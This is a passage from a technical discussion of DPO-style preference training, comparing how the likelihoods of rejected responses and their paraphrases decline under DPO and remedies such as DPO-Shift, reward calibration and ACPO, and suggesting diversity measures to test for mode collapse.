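At the same margin, the rejected response falls half as far as under DPO, but its paraphrase falls less than a third as far. Much of the paraphrase's fall under DPO was part of the general decline, which the smaller weight mostly removes. The difference between the two paraphrases shrinks much less, from 1.02 to 0.78. A model trained this way would still favour good wordings over bad ones, but it could keep using the bad ones almost as often as before.

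There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrasings under their remedy and found that their likelihood fell more slowly than with ordinary DPO, as did that of almost everything else. The slower decline is good for paraphrases of the preferred response but bad for those of the rejected one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* scored rephrasings of both responses but doesn't report those results separately. The tests of DPO-Shift, reward calibration and ACPO described above measured the likelihood of the original responses and the quality of answers, but didn't measure paraphrases.

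These results also don't measure how varied a model's answers were. Less squeezing should leave more probability on the rarer good answers, so several of these methods could plausibly reduce mode collapse. Researchers could check this by sampling many answers to each prompt and applying the diversity measures that Kirk and colleagues used for summaries.
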